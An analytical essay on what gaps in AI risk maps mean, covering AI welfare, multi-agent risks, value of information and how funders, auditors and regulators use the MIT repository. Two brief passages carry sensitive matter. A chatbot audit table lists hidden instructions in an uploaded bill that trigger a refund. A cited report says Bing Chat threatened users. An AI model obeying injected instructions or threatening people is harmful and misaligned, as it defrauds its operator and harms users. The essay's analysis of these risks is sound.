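Readers usually assume that a thin cell means nobody has worked on the topic. This is the hardest explanation to establish, because it requires ruling out most of the others. White describes a map of reviews on child welfare in poorer countries that contained few reviews on violence against children. The next step was a map of that subject alone, which included original studies as well as reviews.

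Maps often miss studies because of the search terms used. Khalil and colleagues warn that searching a single database is inadequate, and that including an unnecessary word such as "reducing" in a search can exclude relevant studies of air pollution. The mapping reviews they surveyed used from one to 246 information sources, so two maps of the same subject could easily have different gaps.

### AI welfare

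People have certainly worked on AI welfare, but the repository's rule against single-risk documents keeps out specialist reports such as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

The documents rejected from the repository would show how much this rule matters. Between May 2024 and December 2025, Slattery and colleagues received 122 suggested documents and rejected 91. They accepted half of the first 44 but only 9 of the next 78. Anyone could use the team's public spreadsheet to count how many of the rejected documents were about AI welfare. Finding a dozen would suggest that the rule explains much of the thin cell. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the rule matters little, because people who had read the rules may not have suggested such work.

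The original search could also have missed general frameworks that discuss AI welfare. A record had to contain "risk", "harm" or "hazard", but philosophers who write about AI welfare often use terms such as "moral status" and "sentience". Running the search on a few of their abstracts would show whether this was a problem. The category has been in the repository from the start, so late addition doesn't explain the thin cell.

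In the governance map, by contrast, the language model found no mention of AI welfare in the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined. This zero is fairly credible because the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to overstate how much documents cover. But the known bias concerns governance-related language and may not extend to AI welfare, so a keyword search for "sentient" and "personhood" would still be worth the few minutes it takes. The data cover only federal documents, so they would not include a state law denying legal personhood to AI systems.

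The zero is less clear as evidence about lawmakers. On an earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative took the low counts as a sign that legislators care more about model safety than about "human centered risks such as AI Welfare and Rights", although AI welfare concerns harm to machines. It added that AI governance is a new topic and that these risks may have had little attention anywhere. The count would be the same whether legislators had considered AI welfare and dismissed it or had never heard of it.

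AI welfare is also hard to study because there is no accepted test of whether an AI system can suffer. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. If they are right, the lack of a test is a reason to work on methods before paying for large studies.

### Multi-agent risks

The repository added its subdomain for multi-agent risks only in April 2025. Recoding the 56 older documents would show how much of the shortage comes from this late addition. The late addition can't explain the shortage in the governance map, where all 24 subdomains were available for every document and the model still found only nine federal documents that mention multi-agent risks.

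Other labels may explain more of why the cell is thin. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) is about the identities and access rights companies give to AI agents. It quotes the repository's definition of multi-agent risks but also discusses attacks on the protocols agents use. A coder could reasonably put such attacks under security weaknesses, the risk that federal documents mention most often. Someone could check this by searching the 332 documents in that category for passages about interacting systems.

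Some rules also apply to interacting machines without mentioning AI. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, which limits the damage if trading programs trigger one another's sales. AGORA, the archive behind the governance map, generally leaves out such rules. This omission affects the map's coverage of whole industries. In the expert survey, finance had the highest median vulnerability rating on 17 of the 24 risks, yet in every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the federal documents mention it. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care are already heavily regulated, though they doubt that general rules cover everything AI might do there.

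They also suggest that multi-agent risks are too new and technical for most policymakers, partly because no one has settled who is accountable for harm that agents cause. Legislators may have good reason to wait, but researchers have less reason to, since they can already run groups of agents in simulated markets or offices and observe what happens.

### Is the agreement between the two maps independent?

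AI welfare and multi-agent risks are the bottom two of 24 subdomains in both the repository and the governance map. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that both had the same bottom two would be 1 in 276. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but neglect is only one of the other possible reasons.

Both maps use the same taxonomy, and some of the same people worked on both. A narrow category will hold few items no matter which documents are sorted. An entry on multi-agent risks has to involve harm from the interaction of several AI systems, whereas "lack of capability or robustness" covers almost any malfunction. If the team had included multi-agent risks in the security subdomain, neither map would have shown a gap.

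However, the taxonomy alone does not determine the ranking. Unfair discrimination is the most widely covered risk in the repository, at 63% of documents, but only 87 of the 684 federal documents (13%) mention it. The two maps also contain different documents, and people coded one while a language model coded the other, so a faulty search or careless coding is unlikely to have produced the same two gaps in both.

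A more independent check needs different categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written to support audits of AI systems, compares its categories with those of other frameworks. It finds that only frameworks written specifically about agents have strong coverage of agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some autonomy. This suggests that general frameworks do leave the subject out, but that readers can find the work elsewhere. The check is only partly independent, because the MIT repository is one of the sources compared. Agentic AI also includes single agents acting alone.

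Silva's count of conference papers is less closely tied to the MIT categories because it sorts papers by research topic instead of by MIT subdomain, and multi-agent safety and AI welfare are both rare there too. Still, the people who write frameworks, bills and papers read one another's work. If the best-known frameworks omit AI welfare, legislative staff who use them as checklists will probably omit it as well, so several maps with the same gap may provide little more evidence than one.

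### When a full cell hides weak evidence

A practice can be widely recommended without being settled. All 13 documents in the mitigation map recommend risk management, but Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. Many of them apparently did not know what it was. Frameworks also use "red teaming" for different methods carried out by different people, so two entries in the same full cell may have little in common.

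*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable the systems were. A cell with fifty papers based on such tests would look well researched but might contain little about harm. Casper and his colleagues also point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases remain. A map with a single cell for bias would count research on both together, and most of it could be about the easier problem.

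Laws can fill a cell without requiring much. Hung and colleagues describe a document that calls for a roadmap for monitoring security weaknesses but sets no criteria for assessing them. Their measure of depth covers how detailed a document's provisions are, but not whether they work.

Quality ratings would help readers interpret a thin cell. BEAM Exchange, which maps evidence on market-based ways to reduce poverty, has marked every document as high or low confidence since 2017, according to Saran and White.

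### Why a lack of evidence does not mean a low risk

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in response to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

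Whether missing evidence counts against a risk depends on how likely the evidence would be to turn up if the risk were real. Suppose someone gives a risk a 50% chance of being real, and nobody has seen any harm from it. If a real risk would have caused visible harm by now nine times out of ten, the probability should fall to about 9%. If it would have done so only one time in ten, the probability should fall only to about 47%. An empty cell is therefore informative only if people looked where they would probably have found evidence of a real risk.

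Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think that much of the evidence about AI would not have turned up:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the product without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth.
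- Researchers come from a small part of the world. Those used to Western debates about race and gender may never test whether a model discriminates by caste.
- Technology companies employ or fund many of the people who study their products.

They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they think the same weakness is a reason to hurry with requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these would produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that such rules are a burden by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do some of this voluntarily. They also call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is hard to accept without an estimate of its cost.

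Their argument shows that an empty cell does not mean a risk is small, but it gives no reason to think the risk is large. People can imagine far more dangers than anyone could study, and most of these would have empty cells too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the paper quotes, go further and argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is meaningless without past data. They may be right that such estimates can't be precise, but anyone who divides up a research budget still has to make some judgement about how likely the risks are.

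### What an answer would be worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much it is expected to improve a decision. For example, suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a harm of 50 if a certain risk is real. Without further research, a company should buy it if the risk has more than a 20% chance of being real, because 20% of 50 is 10.

Suppose the chance is 10%. The company would not buy the safeguard, because it would be spending 10 to avert an expected harm of 5. A study that settled the question would change this decision one time in ten, and the company would then spend 10 to avoid a harm of 50, a gain of 40. The study is therefore worth 10% of 40, or 4.

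If the risk has a 90% chance of being real, the company would buy the safeguard anyway. The study would change that decision only if it found that the risk was not real, which happens one time in ten and saves the 10 that the safeguard costs. The study is therefore worth 1, although the risk is nine times as likely to be real.

The study is worth nothing if nobody would act on the result. For example, the law may already require the safeguard, or the people persuaded by the study may have no authority to buy anything.

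These three risks could have equally empty cells in a map. If each study cost 3, a funder should pay only for the one on the risk with a 10% chance of being real. A study is worth the most, 8, when the chance is 20% and the company's two choices look equally good.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, which can widen the difference. Suppose a study detects a real risk 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If the risk has a 10% chance of being real, the study is still worth 2.3. If the chance is 90%, the study is worth nothing, because the company would buy the safeguard whatever the result. Even a reassuring result would leave a 67% chance that the risk was real.

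No map contains the numbers for this calculation. Expert ratings of severity could give a rough estimate of the harm, but a funder would also need the cost of the safeguard and some idea who would act. For multi-agent risks, companies are deciding now how freely their agents may interact, so a good study could change what they do. Research meant to inform legislation has to start earlier. Hung and colleagues found several federal measures that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days.

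The value of AI welfare research depends mostly on whether anyone would act on the findings. A developer has good reason to pay for a study of whether its training methods cause suffering if it would give up a profitable method that did. It would gain nothing from the study if it would never change its methods, whatever researchers found.

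## How funders, auditors and regulators use the maps

The AI risk maps come with many recommended uses, and several organisations have said publicly that they adopted the maps. Adoption alone doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. To show that, researchers would have to compare the decisions of people who used a map with those of similar people who didn't.

### What gap maps led funders to commission

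Funders in international development and British social policy have used gap maps for longer than anyone in AI. White describes how several of them used the maps to decide what to fund. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, did this most directly. It required applicants to justify each proposed study by reference to a map of existing work.

CEDIL, a research programme funded by the British government, had 3ie make a map of existing gap maps in international development. That map covered 73 others, many of them on health and agriculture and none on transport. After consulting the British development ministry, CEDIL chose disability, transport and access to justice as subjects for new maps. The ministry was about to host a summit on disability and launch two funds for disability work, so it paid for three rapid reviews of the studies in the map of disability programmes.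 Sightsavers, the charity running one of the resulting programmes, used the map's gaps and the reviews to design its projects and their evaluations.

The ministry was already interested in disability, so the map probably influenced which studies it paid for more than how much it spent. The research centre that co-wrote the map also won the ministry's contract for new research. A team that expects to bid for such work has a reason to find gaps, though the centre may well have been the best candidate.

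Porticus, a foundation, compared its grants with a map of research on preventing child maltreatment in institutions. Some grants, mostly for education, were in areas with some research, while others, mostly for safeguarding, were in areas with little. Most of the studies came from rich countries, but Porticus works mainly in poorer ones. It therefore paid to evaluate, in African countries, a programme that researchers had already studied well, but only in the United States. Because of those US studies, a funder looking only for empty cells in the map would have missed this gap.

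Maps can also show funders that more research exists than they expected. The team mapping research on youth violence for YEF, a British centre that works to prevent it, expected to find 400 to 600 studies and found more than 2,000. YEF mainly used summaries of the reviews among these studies to decide which programmes to fund and evaluate.

These cases are too weak to support White's claim that maps are "a proven way of getting evidence into use". White was chief executive of the Campbell Collaboration, whose staff made several of the maps, and chose the cases to illustrate the approach. In every case, the organisation that commissioned the map had already planned how to use it. None of the cases includes a comparison with similar funders that had no map, so nobody can tell what the funders with maps would have commissioned without them.

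White also accepts that a map alone may not help much, since officials may lack the time or skill to read the research papers it points them to. Porticus had to pay for a guidebook that summarised the findings of the studies on its map.

### Funders of AI research

Coefficient Giving funded the AI Risk Repository but had no part in its design or analysis, according to Slattery and colleagues. This funding isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving uses the repository, since a funder can support a map as a public resource without using it to choose grants. Slattery and colleagues recommend the repository to developers, policymakers, auditors and researchers, but they don't list funders as a separate group, and neither does the MIT AI Risk Initiative's account of who uses its work.

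An AI funder could easily copy IMMANA's rule. Someone proposing a study of AI welfare would then have to explain which questions the specialist literature leaves open, not just cite the finding that 3% of frameworks mention the topic. A funder could also sort its past grants by subdomain, as Porticus did, to see whether its spending matches its own view of which risks are serious.

### A checklist for a customer-service chatbot

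Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design. They suggest that auditors organise their work by the seven domains and take ideas for tests from the individual entries.

Suppose an electricity supplier wants to assess a chatbot that can answer questions about bills, look up accounts and refund up to £50. The chatbot runs on another company's language model. The supplier could investigate twelve of the subdomains itself.

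| Subdomain | What could go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Customers with foreign names get fewer offers of payment plans | Send identical requests under different names |
| Toxic content | The chatbot replies to an angry customer with insults | Send it abusive messages |
| Unequal performance across groups | It misunderstands people who write poor English | Ask the same questions in fluent and broken English |
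| Loss of privacy | It gives a customer's new address to a former partner | Request account details with incomplete identification |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | Hidden instructions in an uploaded bill trigger a refund | Hire testers to attempt it |
| False information | It invents a discount | Have staff compare a sample of answers with company policy |
| Fraud and manipulation | A criminal uses it to take over an account | Try known scams |
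| Overreliance | During a power cut, someone on a home ventilator asks it for help and doesn't call the emergency line | Simulate emergencies |
| Loss of human autonomy | It refuses refunds and nobody reviews its decisions | Have staff decide a sample of refusals afresh |
| Lack of capability or robustness | It miscalculates bills on an unusual tariff | Test rare types of account |
| Lack of transparency | Staff can't explain a refusal to the customer | Ask them to reconstruct several from the records |
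| Multi-agent risks | Customers' own AI agents find a request that always earns a refund and repeat it | Run test agents against it |

The supplier would need information from the model's developer on five more subdomains: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and environmental harm. Two others (inequality and worse jobs, and the devaluation of human work) depend on its plans for call-centre staff, which no test of the software would reveal. The supplier can do little about the last five (damage to the information ecosystem, concentration of power, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and AI welfare), so a sentence on each would be enough.

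The checklist is most useful for cases like the ventilator, which a team thinking about bills could easily overlook. But *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it" because the repository supplies none of the checks in the right-hand column.

The list also has gaps. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public-sector teams, has separate categories for financial losses and for whether people can contest a decision and obtain redress. The repository has no separate subdomain for either.

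In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe an older technique that could find further problems. A group uses prompts such as "timing" and "amount" to ask "what if" questions about the system, such as "What if a customer sends the same refund request twice?" or "What if the chatbot confuses pounds with pence?" Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that the resulting risk register, the organisation's list of identified risks, record the scope of the assessment, its assumptions, how the team found each risk, and any later changes.

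The supplier still has to decide which problems matter most. The British toolkit scores each problem's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Suppose invented discounts are almost certain to cost about £30,000 over the next year. They score 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which gives 10. A 10% chance of a privacy breach costing £2 million scores 2 and 5, which also gives 10, although the expected loss is £200,000.

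Scoring is better than treating every item equally, but it can still rank risks badly. The toolkit's impact table also has no threshold for injuries or deaths. Under the toolkit, teams should consult experts about harms that are hard to quantify, as the supplier would have to do for the customer on a ventilator.

### Companies that have adopted the repository

The clearest adopter is Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, writes on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website that the repository gave the company "a structured starting point" for its own taxonomy of risks. The MIT mitigation taxonomy also influenced how the company organised its controls. The resulting framework connects over 80 risk scenarios with more than 100 controls and 100 regulations. Credo AI's *Agentic AI* page describes this framework as the basis of a free online hub. Eisenberg also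 gave the repository's team feedback, so his account isn't entirely independent.

IBM has included the repository in Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), the tools help users move between several risk taxonomies, including the repository and taxonomies from NIST and OWASP, a software security group. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes AI agents that use the same tools to identify the risks of a proposed application and fill in questionnaires about it. IBM's business customers have used its own risk atlas, but that doesn't show they have used the MIT repository.

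The initiative highlights five examples of organisations using the MIT work to make something else: Credo AI's framework, open-source risk tools, a comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks, a governance toolkit called ResAI, and an incident tracker. It also reports that companies use the repository in internal risk assessments. This is plausible, but outsiders seldom see such assessments.

The initiative's other figures, including more than 370,000 website users and more than 360 citations, measure reach but don't show whether any assessment improved. Researchers could test that by asking forty teams to assess the same chatbot and giving half of them the checklist. Experts who don't know which teams had the checklist would then judge how many serious problems each team found. They should also count trivial problems, because a long checklist could distract a team from the few problems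 that matter.

### Labelling incidents

The AI Incident Database uses the MIT taxonomies to label its records of harm. Simon Mylius, now a researcher at the MIT initiative, generated the labels automatically. They cover each incident's domain and subdomain, the entity behind it, and its intent and timing. Visitors can select a label and read the matching incidents. The electricity supplier, for example, could look through 193 cases of fraud, scams and manipulation for ideas to test.

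The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents, which the table compares with the risks in the repository.

| Label | Incidents | Repository entries |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 71% | 42% |
| Caused by humans | 28% | 38% |
| Intentional | 42% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 57% | 35% |
| Before deployment | 2% | 13% |
| After deployment | 97% | 62% |

The figures on timing are unsurprising, but those on cause are more doubtful. The database lists 281 incidents as caused by humans and 283 under malicious actors and misuse. These may not be the same incidents, but the close match suggests that the classifier mostly labelled deliberate misuse as human-caused and everything else as AI-caused. Under the database's own definition, a harm is also human-caused if developers chose poor training data.

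Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. If a risk caused by developers' mistakes is labelled as AI-caused, a regulator following this advice could neglect the developers.

The labels are also very concentrated. Assuming one subdomain per incident, 253 of the 261 system safety incidents involve a lack of capability or robustness. Only six of the misuse incidents involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Someone preparing for a rare disaster therefore has very few examples to study, though there are plenty for someone testing a chatbot for fraud.

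### Governments

Slattery and colleagues recommend that regulators use the repository to give concrete meaning to vague legal terms such as "harm" and "high-risk". It could supply examples for guidance under laws such as the EU's AI Act, but examples don't establish where to set legal thresholds, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is and who would bear it.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that governments use its work to inform risk assessments and map policy, but the British toolkit doesn't mention the Initiative's repository. The toolkit has nine categories of its own, including legal compliance, fairness, security, and accountability. It asks departments to decide how much of each type of risk they will accept, and encourages them to share their records of AI risks with two central teams. A single toolkit is weak evidence of how often other governments rely on the repository.

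The toolkit's categories are probably more convenient for a department buying software, because they match the existing responsibilities of people such as lawyers, security staff and finance officers. The repository would be more useful to the central teams, which have to think about harms that no single department would notice.

### Evidence gaps in the International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), identifies gaps in the evidence without using a coded map. Each section describes these gaps, along with recent developments and the main difficulties for policymakers. More than 30 people wrote the report, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

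The writers can therefore describe a gap as a question that nobody has answered. For example, they report that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. A coded map would easily miss this gap because fraud appears in 37% of the repository's documents and is among the largest categories in the Incident Database, so its cell looks full in both.

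Their discussion of biological weapons raises another such question. AI systems can provide detailed laboratory instructions, but it is hard to assess how far practical obstacles still prevent people from obtaining a weapon. Counting papers on biological risk wouldn't show that this question was open.

The disadvantage of having experts name the gaps is that readers can't check them by recoding and recounting entries, as they can with the repository. A different group of experts might have named different gaps, and no protocol would show which group was right. Wide review reduces this problem, because many people with different interests would all have to miss a gap for it to be left out.

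The choice of topics also limits what readers can infer. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. The lack of a stated gap on energy use therefore doesn't mean that the evidence is good.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, both editions cite its work, and the first edition is one of the repository's sources. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the repository article, was also in the 2026 edition's writing group. So when the editions and the repository agree that something is a risk, their agreement is only partly independent.

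### Misuses and the map-makers' answers

Slattery and colleagues suggest that an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses each relevant subdomain. A company could do this in two dozen short paragraphs that give account takeovers no more attention than the devaluation of human work. Ziosi and colleagues, who include Slattery, repeat an earlier warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when little empirical data supports them.

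In the repository team's survey, experts rated the severity of risks to the whole world, so their ratings don't solve the electricity supplier's problem. False information may be among the most severe global risks but cost this company only £30,000 a year. The team also recommends that people working in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, consider a specialised taxonomy.

Adopters can also settle on their categories too early. The Incident Database's page still lists 23 subdomains, without multi-agent risks. If two companies' AI agents drove up prices by reacting to each other, the database would have no obvious label for the incident. Eisenberg's description of Credo AI's framework likewise refers to the repository's third version, with 65 source documents.

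Slattery and colleagues answer that the repository can change. They review proposed documents twice a year, date each version, and promise to say so on the website if they stop maintaining it. But these measures don't update the copies that other organisations have built into their products. Stable categories also make it possible for a company to compare this year's incidents with last year's. The best compromise is probably to record which version each label comes from and recode older items when a new category matters. IBM's tools also let users add their own risks and link them to existing taxonomies.

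Funders could make a more expensive mistake by paying for research wherever a map looks empty. Slattery and colleagues partly encourage this by suggesting that their database can guide research priorities. Elsewhere in the article, they more carefully call for studies of how likely and severe the risks are and which mitigations work best.

The announcement of the repository by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) shows how the mistake could happen. It quotes the researcher Taniel Yusef, who says that studies of risk are hard to find in specialised areas such as weapons and military decision support. A funder might check the repository for such studies, but its rule against single-sector documents would exclude most of them.
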